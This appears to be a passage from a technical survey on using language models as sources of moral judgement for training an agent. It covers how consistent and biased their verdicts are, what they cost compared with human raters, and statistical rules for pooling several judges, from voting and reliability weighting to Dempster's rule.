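A consistent source gives the same answer when nothing relevant has changed. The simplest test is to repeat the question. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026), in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, put 2,939 dilemmas from the same Reddit forum to four models, three times each. The temperature was 0.4, which allows some random variation. The models could blame the narrator, the other party, both or neither, or decline to give a verdict. GPT-4.1 gave the same verdict in all three runs for 96.1% of the dilemmas, and DeepSeek V3 for 86.6%.

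AMULED uses a temperature of 0, which removes most of this variation between runs. It also removes a useful warning, because the dilemmas on which a model varied were those where small changes to the text were most likely to alter its verdict.

Human raters also change their minds. To measure how often, researchers would have to ask the same people about the same scenarios again, after long enough for them to have forgotten their answers. Most studies report agreement between different raters, which does not measure this.

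### New wording, order and format

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva also changed how each dilemma was told while keeping the moral conflict the same. Removing a sentence or changing a trivial detail altered 7.5% of the verdicts, about as many as repeating the question would. Retelling the story from another point of view altered 24.3%. Across all the edits, 54% of verdicts that nobody was at fault changed, compared with 8.9% of verdicts that blamed the other party.

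Changes to the instructions mattered just as much. When models had to explain before giving a verdict, 22.8% of their verdicts differed from those they gave when the verdict came first. Moving the same instructions from the user's message to the system prompt changed 22.5% of verdicts on average, and 39% for GPT-4.1. When the researchers removed the instructions and let the models answer freely, 55% of the verdicts differed, and the models blamed the narrator in 9.2% of cases, down from 38.2%. Some of that difference may come from turning free text into verdicts, since two people who sorted 100 such replies into the five categories agreed on only 66.1% of them.

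Models appeared more consistent in other tests. *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026) tested five recent models on ten pairs of paraphrased scenarios. Each model gave both versions the same verdict in nine or ten pairs, with or without extended reasoning. With only ten pairs, any model's true rate could differ from the measured rate by about 20 percentage points. The paraphrases also resemble van Nuenen and Sachdeva's small edits more than their changes of viewpoint, so the two results are compatible. Extended reasoning does not reliably prevent inconsistency either. In van Nuenen and Sachdeva's tests, four models designed for it still changed 19.4% of their verdicts across different instructions.

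The names and order of the options can also affect models' judgements. Takemoto (2024), in *The moral machine experiment on large language models*, gave models dilemmas in which a self-driving car with failed brakes must hit one of two groups. Like people, the models preferred to save more lives, but were more uncompromising. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that renaming "Case 1" and "Case 2" as "(A)" and "(B)" shifted the answers. They concluded that earlier findings about models' moral preferences do not hold.

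In *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, Huang (2026) separated several of these effects. He asked ten recent models about 20 moral dilemmas in 1.35 million trials, varying whether the question asked for approval or opposition, which option came first and what the options were called. A model with a settled view should answer yes to "do you approve?" and no to "do you oppose?", or the reverse. All 23 configurations of the models showed at least one bias.

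Claude Sonnet 4.5 without extended reasoning had a bias of −0.91 on a scale from −1 to 1. A preference for the word "no" accounted for 0.70 of this, and a preference for the option printed last for 0.21. GPT-5.6-Luna had an apparent bias of only −0.08, so it would have passed a simple test with flipped questions. When the options had neutral labels such as A and B, however, it had a bias of 0.42 towards the option that affirmed the question. A designer who checks for only one kind of bias may therefore pick the wrong model.

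AMULED's query always lists the upward move first. A model biased towards the first option would favour moving up, whatever was in the cell above. All five moral clusters would share this bias because they use the same model and the same list, and the robot would learn it along with the ethical judgements. The designer can counter this by asking the question in several orders and averaging the answers. Four orders are enough to put each move in each position once.

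Huang offers another remedy, in which the model states its decision in free text and a second model records it. This removes the fixed options from the question but needs an extra query for every verdict. Recording models from two families agreed on 99.3% of the decisions they both scored. The results also correlated closely with the models' own ratings of the options, with a median correlation of 0.87.

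A source may also be inconsistent across questions. For example, it may judge breaking a promise worse than being unfair, and being unfair worse than being disrespectful, but being disrespectful worse than breaking a promise. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) tested five models on 12 sets of short scenarios that set one moral principle against another. The answers formed a consistent ranking of the principles in 36 of the 60 combinations of model and set. The order of the two options also affected the choices. People show similar reversals in moral choice tasks, so using human raters instead would not remove the problem.

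### Inaction and the narrator's side

Some biases favour a particular moral conclusion. *Omission bias* is the tendency to judge harm caused by acting more harshly than equal harm caused by doing nothing. Lee, Song and colleagues (2026) tested for it in *OMIT the Action* by describing each situation twice. In one example, a friend can kill a badly injured deer to end its suffering. In the first version the friend waits for an instruction, and in the second will proceed unless someone objects. A judge who thinks the deer should die would give the instruction in the first version and stay silent in the second. A judge who does nothing in both versions accepts opposite outcomes, which reveals a preference for inaction itself.

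GPT-4o-mini, the model behind AMULED's five sources, chose inaction in both versions of 45% of the scenarios. Gemini 2.0 Flash did so in only 6%, but it chose to act in both versions of 23%, which is inconsistent in the other direction. These rates come from 218 hard scenarios, which the researchers kept because versions of a model reasoning from five moral theories reached opposite conclusions on them. Across the eight models, omission bias averaged about 30% on these scenarios and 12% on a sample of the rejected ones. Lee, Song and colleagues cite work by Cheung and colleagues in which models showed stronger omission bias than people did.

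Omission bias should have little effect in the milk grid, because every option is a move. It could matter more on AMULED's road, where keeping to the current lane may look like inaction and a biased judge would then undervalue a lane change that rescues someone. Lee, Song and colleagues found that the bias decreased when they prompted models to consider moral principles before answering, and AMULED's prompt already includes this instruction. But lower omission bias sometimes came with a shift towards acting in both versions, so the designer should measure both the bias and the overall tendency to act.

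Models also tend to side with whoever tells the story. *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026) presented conflicts from both parties' perspectives and found that a model supported the narrator both times in 45.3% of cases. After the model was trained through reinforcement learning to argue about moral questions, reversing the order of the options changed 6.6% of its verdicts on ambiguous scenarios, down from 14.3%, but it still sided with both narrators in 44% of cases.

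Four carefully chosen worked examples in the prompt worked better than training. With these examples, the untrained model changed 2.1% of its verdicts when the order changed and sided with both narrators in 26.8% of cases. Arbitrary examples also made the verdicts more consistent but did not reduce the model's support for narrators.

### Confidence and human uncertainty

A source's judgements can be consistent but overconfident. Because AMULED builds its reward from probabilities, a model that assigns 0.95 to one answer on a question that divides people would push the agent strongly toward that answer.

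Kwon, Vecchietti and colleagues (2026), in *Dropouts in Confidence*, measured the confidence of 32 open models on the self-driving car dilemmas. They created 1,000 scenarios for each of nine moral dimensions, such as the number of lives at stake, the ages of the people, and whether the car must swerve or stay on course. They read the probabilities that a model assigned to "1" and "2" as the next word, and calculated:

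confidence = (p₁ − p₂)²

A model that assigns 0.5 to each option has a confidence of 0. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 give 0.64.

In a large international survey that used the same dilemmas, people strongly preferred to save more lives but showed little preference between swerving and staying on course. Most of the models were about equally confident in both cases. Confidence varied far more between models than between moral dimensions. Most Gemma models were highly confident throughout, while the Llama models tended to be hesitant. If a designer averages the probabilities from a Gemma model and a Llama model, the Gemma model will usually have more influence, simply because of how its developers built it.

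Kwon and colleagues then added randomness to the models by switching off a random 5% or 10% of the attention weights, which control how strongly a model relates each word to the others. At 10%, 24 models moved closer to the human preferences, seven moved further away and one stayed the same. For Llama-3.1-70B, the distance from the human preferences across the nine dimensions fell from 0.70 to 0.55.

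The researchers attribute the improvement to reduced overconfidence, but their measurements suggest a different explanation. They measured uncertainty as entropy, which is 0 when a model is certain of its choice and 1 when it gives both cases equal probability. If a model assigns 0.9 to Case 1 in each of two scenarios, its average entropy per scenario is 0.47. The entropy of its average probabilities is also 0.47, because its probabilities are the same in both scenarios. If a second model assigns 0.9 to Case 1 in one scenario and 0.9 to Case 2 in the other, its average entropy per scenario is still 0.47, but its average probabilities are equal, so their entropy is 1.

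Adding randomness raised the entropy of the average probabilities but left the average entropy per scenario almost unchanged. The models were therefore about as confident in individual cases, on average, but their answers depended more on the scenario, as the second model's do. Perhaps the randomness weakened a bias towards one of the two labels, which would fit the label effects that Oh and Demberg found. However, the gains largely survived when Kwon and colleagues renamed the options.

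It is also unclear what a model's confidence should match because, as with a pooled label, an average human preference close to zero may mean either that people were unsure or that they disagreed with each other. Kwon and colleagues question whether a machine should copy human uncertainty at all, since a model that samples its decision from equal probabilities will act unpredictably when the stakes are high.

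### What the judgements cost

Cheap labels are useful only if the agent trained on them behaves well. Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023) made an early direct comparison in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, training some language models on human preferences and others on those of PaLM 2, a Google model. Human evaluators compared the models' outputs with those of a baseline trained on neither. In summarising texts, they preferred the model trained on AI feedback to the baseline 71% of the time, and the model trained on human feedback 73% of the time. For helpful dialogue, the figures were 63% and 64%. The differences between AI and human feedback were not statistically significant in either task.

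The task closest to ethics was harmless dialogue. Evaluators read each reply separately and judged 88% of them harmless after training on AI feedback, 76% after training on human feedback and 64% for the baseline. These figures don't show that PaLM 2 could weigh one moral consideration against another. Lee, Phatale and colleagues also tried combining human and AI feedback, but saw no improvement over human feedback alone.

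In a 2023 estimate, labelling with a model cost less than a tenth as much as human annotation, but prices and models have changed since. Later studies tend to report total costs. Russo and colleagues spent $1,256.53 on all their experiments, in which ten models each had to produce as many verdicts as the human readers had. That task alone required about 518,000 verdicts with explanations. If the total covers all of them, each cost at most a quarter of a cent. Models that reason at length before answering would cost more.

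At an assumed wage of $15 an hour, a human rater's ten-second judgement costs about 4 cents, and a careful one that takes a minute costs 25 cents. Recruitment, training and checking add to the cost, and a designer who wants a majority vote needs at least three raters.

AMULED's method costs more than the price of a single label suggests, because it asks five questions about every state. If the ethical training lasted 100,000 steps, a round number for illustration, querying the five sources at a quarter of a cent per query would cost $1,250. Asking each question in four orders to cancel position bias would raise this to $5,000, or 5 cents per step, which is slightly more than the wages for one quick human judgement per step. The model's advantages would then be speed and having five moral perspectives, rather than cost.

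Several techniques reduce the cost of judgements. An agent in a small grid often returns to the same state, so the program can store the language model's replies and reuse them. Training a reward model on a set number of judged comparisons, such as 10,000, fixes the cost of judging in advance, however long the agent trains. Sending only some cases to human evaluators can reduce the cost further.

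However, a reward model learns from the agent's behaviour at the start of training, and its examples become less representative as the agent changes. Lee, Phatale and colleagues tested the alternative of querying a language model throughout training. They scored each reply by averaging the possible ratings from 1 to 10, weighted by the probability the model assigned to each. If a model assigns 0.5 to a rating of 7 and 0.5 to a rating of 9, the score is 8. With a small version of PaLM 2 as the judge, evaluators preferred the resulting summaries 60% of the time over those produced using a reward model trained on the same judge's labels.

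Querying the language model also takes time. If each reply takes two seconds, 500,000 queries made one after another take about 278 hours. PPO collects a batch of trips before it updates the policy, and the ethical reward does not affect where the robot goes within that batch, so the program can send all the queries for a batch in parallel. With 50 running at a time, the total time falls to less than six hours. Fifty people could divide the work in the same way, but somebody would have to recruit and instruct them first.

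The speed of model labelling also makes it easier to correct a flawed question. Lambert notes that researchers turned to AI feedback partly because it speeds up experiments. If the template omits a relevant fact, a designer can revise it and repeat all the labelling overnight, whereas human raters would all have to be paid again.

AI labels are cheap, but collecting more of them does not correct their bias. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: A Statistical Perspective* (2026) describes an AI label as a stand-in for the probability that people would prefer one option, and warns that its bias affects everything the agent learns from it. Collecting ten times as many labels reduces random error by a factor of about three, but it does not reduce a bias toward inaction or toward the first option listed, because the new labels have the same bias.

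| Measure | Human raters | Language models | Measured against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement on 500 ETHICS scenarios (Machidon and colleagues) | 88.1% with each other | 88.3–88.9% with the human majority, 91.2% with each other (leading models) | Majority of three annotators, or the other judge |
| Gap in the share of "acceptable" verdicts (Russo and colleagues) | Serve as the reference | 0.22 for a council, 0.25 for the best single models | Readers of a Reddit forum |
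| Moral themes missed (Skorski and Landowska) | 52.7% | 19.4% | Labels estimated from all annotators |
| Absent themes reported (Skorski and Landowska) | 10.1% | 16.1% | Labels estimated from all annotators |
| Harmless replies after training on the feedback (Lee, Phatale and colleagues) | 76% | 88% | Ratings by human evaluators |
| Same verdict in three runs (van Nuenen and Sachdeva) | No comparable figure | 87–96% of dilemmas | The model's own earlier answers |
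| Verdicts changed by a new point of view (van Nuenen and Sachdeva) | No comparable figure | 24.3% | The model's own earlier answers |
| Confidence across moral dimensions (Kwon and colleagues) | Varies widely | Varies little within most models | International survey of car dilemmas |
| Cost per label, 2023 estimate (Lee, Phatale and colleagues) | More than 10 times the model's | Less than a tenth of the human cost | Each other |

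## Averaging, voting and weighting sources by reliability

Once every source has supplied a belief vector, an aggregation rule combines the vectors into one verdict. The simplest rules do not account for how reliable each source is. More elaborate rules give more weight to sources that are usually right, which requires a way to identify those sources.

### Four simple rules

Suppose the robot stands on the bottom edge of the milk grid, so that it can only move up, left or right. Five sources give these invented beliefs:

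| Source or rule | Up | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source 1 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.05 |
| Source 2 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.05 |
| Source 3 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| Source 4 | 0.00 | 0.05 | 0.95 |
| Source 5 | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.05 |
| Majority vote | 3 votes | 1 vote | 1 vote |
| Maximum belief | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| Mean | 0.31 | 0.45 | 0.24 |
| Weighted mean | 0.45 | 0.44 | 0.11 |

The four rules below each rank the three moves differently. Under *majority vote*, each source votes for the action in which it has the highest belief, and moving up wins. *Maximum belief* scores each action by the highest belief that any source has in it, and moving right wins. The *mean* averages each column, and moving left wins. The *weighted mean* multiplies each row by a weight before adding, with weights that sum to 1. The first three sources have weights of 0.3 each and the other two 0.05 each, which puts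 moving up just ahead of moving left.

Majority vote ignores confidence, so three sources that barely prefer moving up outvote two that are nearly certain of something else. Maximum belief lets the most confident source decide, which is risky because some models are highly confident about everything, as Kwon and colleagues found. The mean favours moving left because four of the five sources consider it the best move or close to it. This is a reasonable compromise, but the mean gives a careless source as much weight as a careful one. The weighted mean can correct this if the designer has good grounds for the weights.

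### Weights from accuracy

For a yes-or-no question, there is a known best answer to how much weight each source should get. Berend and Kontorovich (2013), in *Consistency of weighted majority votes*, credit it to work by Nitzan and Paroush in 1982. If the sources make their mistakes independently, and a source is right with probability p, its vote should have the weight

weight = log(p / (1 − p))

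The formula follows from Bayes' rule. A source with an accuracy of 0.85 answers "wrong" 85% of the time when an act is wrong and 15% of the time when it is acceptable. Its answer of "wrong" therefore multiplies the odds that the act is wrong by 0.85/0.15, or about 5.7. If the sources are independent, their factors multiply, and taking logarithms turns the product into a sum of votes.

With natural logarithms, accuracies of 0.50, 0.70, 0.85 and 0.95 give weights of 0, 0.85, 1.73 and 2.94, respectively. One source with an accuracy of 0.85 counts about as much as two with an accuracy of 0.70. A source that is wrong more often than right has a negative weight, so its vote counts for the opposite answer.

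Many sources are better at recognising one answer than the other. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan, 2026) gives the version of the formula for this case. Suppose a strict judge labels 90% of wrong acts and 40% of acceptable acts as wrong. Its verdict of "wrong" adds log(0.9/0.4) = 0.81 to the score against the act, while its verdict of "acceptable" subtracts log(0.6/0.1) = 1.79, so "acceptable" is the stronger evidence.

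Now consider an act on which a person and a language model disagree. Three prompts to the model, each with an accuracy of 0.70, give the verdict "wrong". One human rater with an accuracy of 0.85 gives the verdict "acceptable". Both answers were equally likely beforehand. If all four sources err independently, the odds that the act is wrong are

(0.70/0.30)³ × (0.15/0.85) ≈ 2.24

which corresponds to a probability of about 0.69. But if the three prompts always err together, the second and third add no information to the first, and they should count as one source. The odds fall to (0.70/0.30) × (0.15/0.85) ≈ 0.41, and "acceptable" now has a probability of about 0.71.

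Partial dependence can also reverse the verdict. If the three prompts give one shared answer on some fraction of questions and answer independently on the rest, the human's verdict becomes as well supported as theirs when that fraction reaches only 16%. Here, the fraction equals the *correlation* between any two prompts' errors, which is 0 for unrelated errors and 1 for identical ones.

### Estimating accuracy without known answers

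The weights depend on accuracies, which a designer seldom knows. The *Dawid–Skene method*, published in 1979, estimates both the accuracies and the correct answers, as Skorski and Landowska did for their annotators. It starts by guessing each answer, usually from a majority vote. It scores each source by how often it matches the guesses, then guesses the answers again with more weight on the sources that scored well. It repeats both steps until the estimates stop changing much.

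Suppose Ana, Ben and Cleo answer ten yes-or-no questions. They all agree on three. Ana disagrees with the other two on one question, Ben on two and Cleo on four. Measured against the majority, their accuracies are 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6, which give weights of 2.20, 1.39 and 0.41. On the question where Ana disagrees with the others, her weight exceeds their combined weight, so her answer has a 0.60 probability of being correct. Scoring everyone against the revised answers lowers the accuracies to 0.89, 0.76 and 0.50, and raises that probability to 0.72.

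Ana can overturn a majority here because she agreed with the majority on the other nine questions, which is the method's only evidence of her competence.

The example gives each person a single accuracy, but the full method estimates a table for each source, with the probability of each verdict for each true answer. A choice among four moves requires 16 entries per source. Such tables need a lot of data, as *AGORA* (Ahn, 2026) showed with five language models that rated news summaries. With 1,600 summaries, the Dawid–Skene scores had a rank correlation of 0.555 with human ratings, compared with 0.521 for the plain mean. With only 50 summaries, the advantage almost disappeared, at 0.529 compared with 0.526.

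AGORA, Ahn's own method, describes each judge on a five-point scale with five numbers instead of 25. One measures how closely the judge's ratings track quality, and the other four describe how strictly the judge uses the scale. AGORA scored 0.556 on the full set and 0.550 on 50 summaries. A designer can ask a language model about thousands of grid positions, so data is mainly scarce for human raters.

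If some questions do have trusted answers, the designer could use those answers to select the best judges or to correct every judge's scores. *Calibrate, Don't Curate* (2026) found that correcting the whole panel usually works better than keeping only the most accurate judges.

### Shared errors and the effective number of judges

Neither the log-odds weights nor the Dawid–Skene method allows for sources that make the same mistakes. A standard formula from survey statistics shows how much this matters. If n judges have errors with an average correlation of r, their average verdict is only as precise as that of a smaller number of independent judges:

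effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

Five prompts with a correlation of r = 0.5 count as about 1.7 independent judges. Adding more prompts raises the effective number towards 1/r, so at this correlation even a thousand prompts count as no more than two independent judges.

Researchers have recently measured r for language models on several kinds of question. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models whether one sentence follows from another, and used the majority answer of 100 human annotators as the reference. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked models which of two replies is better. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared three models' forecasts on 568 questions. The last effective number in the table was calculated from the formula.

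| Judges | Task | Average error correlation | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine models from seven families (Kohli) | Does one sentence follow from another? | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| Five small open models, two prompt formats each (Hossain and colleagues) | Which reply is better? | 0.21 | 3.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 (Hossain and colleagues) | Which reply is better? | 0.56 | 1.4 |
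| The same three models (Hossain and colleagues) | Which reply is better, on a safety dataset? | 0.60 | 1.4 |
| GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini (*The Oracle's Fingerprint*) | Forecasting | 0.77 | 1.2 |

People's errors seem to overlap less. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* cites correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters, and Kohli estimates that ten human annotators are worth 4.0 to 5.8 independent ones. Kohli's estimate is approximate because it treats the annotators as interchangeable.

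Using more accurate models does not solve the problem. The three leading models in Hossain and colleagues' test were each right 91% to 93% of the time on the general dataset, but their mistakes coincided far more often than those of the small models. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, found the same pattern among 71 models on multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random choices, and pairs of more accurate models did so more often.

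Unanimous agreement is weaker evidence of a correct answer when judges share errors. Kohli's nine models all agreed on 319 of 1,000 questions, and 9.1% of those answers were wrong. Independent judges with the same accuracies would have been wrong on about 0.02%. A majority vote can also be less accurate than the best single model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions and the best single model on 90.5%, although at least one model was right on 98.4%. Pooling can still help, but it gave the council of models in Russo and colleagues' tests only a small gain.

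AMULED gives one model five moral prompts, and none of these studies tested that arrangement. The closest evidence is mixed. On one of Hossain and colleagues' datasets, two prompt formats for the same model shared no more errors than different models did, but on another they shared considerably more. Kohli found that rewording the prompt left the correlation unchanged and that chain-of-thought reasoning, which AMULED uses, raised it from 0.39 to 0.46. A designer would have to measure directly how much the prompts' errors overlap on ethical questions.

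On Kohli's main dataset, the Dawid–Skene method scored 70.7%, slightly below the 72.0% of a plain majority vote. Across four datasets, neither Dawid–Skene nor accuracy weighting closed more than 11% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and that of independent judges.

Balasubramanian and colleagues show how assuming that judges are independent can give a wrong answer a high probability. In their example, judges 1 and 3 usually agree, while judge 2 rarely votes yes with either of them. On one question, judge 1 votes no and the other two vote yes. A formula that uses each judge's error rates but assumes independence gives "yes" a probability of 0.97. The correct probability is 0.04, because judges 2 and 3 hardly ever vote yes together when the answer is yes. Their method estimates such dependencies from the votes. If the pattern of dependence is the same whatever the true answer, the best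 rule is still a weighted vote, but with corrected weights.

Hossain and colleagues recommend collecting a small set of trusted answers, using it to measure the judges' accuracy and shared errors, and then choosing the voting rule. On eight new datasets, their selection procedure chose plain majority voting every time. Adding a different kind of judge may help more than changing the rule. The errors of leading models and small open models correlated at only 0.07, and a mixed panel of eleven models had an effective number of independent judges of 3.8, compared with 1.9 for the six leading models. However, the mixed panel's majority was right 91.5% of the time, less than the 93.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 alone, because the small models were much less accurate.

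### Pooling moral scores by reliability

Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Aggregation and Targeted Embedding Optimization for Collective Moral Reasoning*, applied reliability weighting to moral judgements. They asked several language models to score the moral acceptability of 42,501 dilemmas from the Reddit forum described earlier, on a scale from 0 to 1. Each model gave every dilemma five scores, one for each part of ETHICS.

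Their method resembles Dawid–Skene but works with scores instead of yes-or-no verdicts. It assumes that each dilemma is either acceptable or unacceptable under a given theory, and that each model's scores cluster around one average for acceptable dilemmas and another for unacceptable ones. It then alternates between estimating each cluster's average and spread and estimating the probability that each dilemma is acceptable.

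The estimates correct for differences in how models use the scale, which a plain mean ignores. GPT-4o-mini's scores averaged 0.66 for acceptable cases and 0.42 for unacceptable ones, while GPT-3.5's averaged 0.55 and 0.27. A score of 0.6 from GPT-4o-mini is therefore weak evidence, with odds of about 2.3 to 1 in favour of "acceptable". The same score from GPT-3.5 gives odds of about 8 to 1, because GPT-3.5 rarely scores an unacceptable act so highly.

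Yuan and colleagues tested the method by adding a fake model that answered 0 or 1 at random. Under the plain mean, the fake model agreed with the pooled verdict more closely than any real model did, because its extreme scores moved the average further than the real models' moderate scores. Under reliability weighting, the fake model had little influence.

This test shows that the method resists noise, but it does not show that the pooled verdicts are morally better. Each model was compared with a consensus that it had helped to form, and Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that they had no independent standard. The method also gives each model one set of reliability estimates for all five theories. Llama-2-13B's F1 score, which measures agreement with the consensus from 0 to 100, was 75 on justice but only 38 on deontology, so separate estimates for each theory would have described the model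 better.

Yuan and colleagues then trained Llama-2-13B towards the consensus by adjusting its internal representations of the words for the two theories on which it agreed least. Its score on deontology rose from 38 to 59. With a fifth model in the pool, the gain was only six points. When they pooled four Llama models that agreed poorly with one another, training the outlier lowered its agreement instead. They take this as a sign that the method does not create a consensus where none exists.

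### Reliability in the training data

The same estimates can determine how strongly each judgement affects training. Ordinary preference training treats a comparison that raters decided 3–2 the same as one they decided 5–0. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (Huang, Zong and colleagues, 2026) changes this in two steps.

They first ran the Dawid–Skene method on the raters' choices, with three possible answers: reply A is better, reply B is better, or they are tied. They removed every comparison whose most probable answer was a tie, then gave each remaining comparison a training weight based on how much the reliable raters agreed. For five equally reliable raters and a scaling constant of 1, a unanimous comparison has a weight of 0.88 and a three-to-two split has a weight of 0.51. Contested comparisons that were not removed therefore still influence the model,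 but less than unanimous ones.

On a dataset of 10,461 comparisons by 227 raters, the method raised the score of an eight-billion-parameter Llama model on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult user requests, from 43.7% to 46.6%. The score was 42.5% without the reliability estimates and 45.4% without the training weights, so most of the gain came from re-estimating the labels. Results varied with the model and training method, and a few scores fell slightly. The raters judged helpfulness, so the experiment does not show whether the method improves ethical behaviour.

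Weighting raters by reliability raised the share of comparisons classed as ties from 12% under simple pooling to 29% on one dataset, and from 12% to 32% on a second. Some of these pairs of replies were presumably equally good, but Huang and colleagues attribute the increase to cases on which raters disagreed. In an ethical dataset, the same step could remove many of the dilemmas on which an agent most needs guidance. Low reliability scores can also be unfair to individual raters, since Huang and colleagues found that those with the lowest scores had mostly labelled too few comparisons for a stable estimate.

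### Weights that depend on the situation

A source may deserve more weight in some situations than in others. For example, GPT-4o-mini makes mistakes with coordinates, which is a reason to trust it less in the milk grid than on the road.

An early system for moral questions made the combination depend on the user as well. In *Contextual Moral Value Alignment Through Context-Based Aggregation*, Dognin, Rios and colleagues (2024) trained five versions of a language model, each to follow one of the five values in Moral Foundations Theory, such as care or authority. A *moral profile* records how strongly a user holds each value. In their formal description, the profile supplies the weights in a sum of five rewards. If a reply scores 0.9 for care and 0.2 for authority, its combined reward is 0.76 for a user with weights of 0.8 and 0.2, and 0.34 for a user with those weights reversed.

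In the system Dognin and colleagues built, another language model reads the question, the profile and the five replies and writes a combined answer, without computing any such explicit sum. They evaluated the system by how many words and phrases its answers shared with reference answers written for the dataset. It scored higher than the alternatives, but overlap in wording is weak evidence that an answer reflects a user's values.

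AGORA also varies the weights, but it bases them on how informative each judge is, whereas a moral profile expresses what a person cares about. A judge has more influence on items in the range of quality where its ratings distinguish well between items. For example, a judge that separates terrible acts from mediocre ones but gives every decent act the top rating would count for more among the bad acts.

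### When the minority has a principle

All the reliability methods described here assume that each question has a true answer, which the sources report with varying accuracy. Yuan and colleagues say they seek a coherent reference rather than moral truth, and Huang and colleagues describe their "true preference" as a statistical device. These descriptions do not change the calculation, which gives less weight to a source that departs from the estimated answers.

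Suppose four sources judge acts by their consequences and a fifth by duties, and the fifth reaches a different verdict on three questions in ten. Its accuracy against the consensus might be 0.70, and that of the others 0.95. Its weight would then be 0.85 and their combined weight 11.8, so it would never change the result when it disagreed with all four. On a set of hard conflicts, it might differ on eight questions in ten. Its weight would then be log(0.2/0.8) = −1.39, and its verdict of "wrong" would count as evidence that the act is acceptable, even if it had applied its theory perfectly throughout.

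The assumption that a true answer exists is easier to defend within a single ethical theory, and Yuan and colleagues keep a separate consensus for each theory. A principled minority loses its influence when a designer pools judgements across theories or across people with different values.

One remedy is to model groups of raters. Each group has its own set of answers, and the method measures each rater's reliability against their own group's answers. It would therefore reduce a deontologist's weight for careless answers, but not for disagreeing with other groups. Dognin and colleagues' moral profiles also keep people's different values separate, but they do not estimate anyone's reliability.

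Another remedy is to keep the full distribution of verdicts. If 60 of 100 raters judge an act wrong, the model learns to predict 60%. Reliability weighting would instead treat the votes as evidence about one hidden answer. If each rater is right 70% of the time and errs independently, the 60–40 split gives odds of about 23 million to one that the act is wrong. An agent trained on that result would receive a strong reward signal on a question that divides people almost evenly.

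Both remedies have drawbacks. Splitting the sources into groups leaves fewer judgements for estimating each group's answers, and keeping the full distribution retains careless verdicts along with considered ones. The groups are also hard to identify from votes alone, because sources that agree with one another and differ from everyone else may share a principle or a blind spot. Kohli notes a related difficulty with his own reference, since the majority label on a divisive question may be only the most popular opinion.

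Correcting for shared errors is still useful when the sources in a group share a principle. Three deontological prompts to one model may together warrant the weight of a single source, but that source can still have its own row in the table.

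## Weighting sources by agreement and merging them with Dempster's rule

The Dawid–Skene method needs many questions to estimate how reliable a source is, but AMULED sets new weights for every question, using only the belief vectors that the sources give for that question. The closer a source's vector is to the others, the higher its weight.

The rule comes from sensor fusion. Fuyuan Xiao published it in 2019 for machines with several sensors, which may indicate different faults because one is broken. Dubey and colleagues replaced the sensors with the five moral clusters. They expect averaging and voting to work best when the sources roughly agree, and chose Xiao's method for cases where the sources disagree.

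### Turning disagreement into weights

The method starts from the entropy of each source's beliefs, the measure of uncertainty that Kwon and colleagues used for language models:

H(p) = −(sum of pⱼ × log pⱼ over all actions j)

The *Jensen–Shannon divergence* uses entropy to compare two belief vectors, p and q:

JS(p, q) = H((p + q)/2) − H(p)/2 − H(q)/2

If two sources favour different actions, the average of their vectors is more spread out than the vectors themselves, and the divergence measures that extra spread. With natural logarithms, it is 0 for identical vectors and about 0.69 for two vectors with no action in common.

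The program calculates the divergence for every pair of sources. For each source i, it then takes the average divergence dᵢ from the other k − 1 sources and turns it into a *credibility*:

cᵢ = (1/dᵢ) / (sum of 1/dₛ over all sources s)

It multiplies the credibility by an entropy factor to obtain the final weight:

wᵢ = cᵢ × e^H(pᵢ) / (sum of cₛ × e^H(pₛ) over all sources s)

With natural logarithms, e^H is roughly the number of actions among which a source divides its belief. It is 1 when all the belief is on one action and 3 when the belief is split equally among three. Dubey and colleagues explain in the appendix to their preprint that the exponential prevents a source with zero entropy from getting zero weight.

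Suppose four sources judge three actions. Two give the same vector, a third is close to them, and the fourth favours a different action.

| Source | Beliefs | Average divergence | Credibility | Entropy factor | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) | 0.079 | 0.295 | 2.45 | 0.29 |
| 2 | (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) | 0.079 | 0.295 | 2.45 | 0.29 |
| 3 | (0.5, 0.4, 0.1) | 0.076 | 0.306 | 2.57 | 0.32 |
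| 4 | (0.1, 0.2, 0.7) | 0.226 | 0.103 | 2.23 | 0.09 |

Source 4 has a weight of 0.09, compared with 0.25 in a plain mean. Source 3 has the highest weight because it is slightly closer to source 4 than sources 1 and 2 are, and its beliefs are slightly less certain. With these weights, the average belief vector is (0.52, 0.32, 0.16), compared with a plain mean of (0.45, 0.30, 0.25).

### Dempster's rule

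The last step draws on *Dempster–Shafer theory*, which Arthur Dempster and Glenn Shafer developed for reasoning with incomplete evidence. It lets a source assign belief to a set of possibilities as well as to a single one. For example, a belief of 0.8 in "up or left" means that one of these two moves is probably best, without indicating which.

*Dempster's rule* combines the beliefs of two sources. For every pair of sets, one from each source, it multiplies the two beliefs and assigns the product to the sets' intersection. If the sets have nothing in common, the product counts as conflict. The rule discards the total conflict, K, and divides the remaining beliefs by 1 − K so that they sum to 1.

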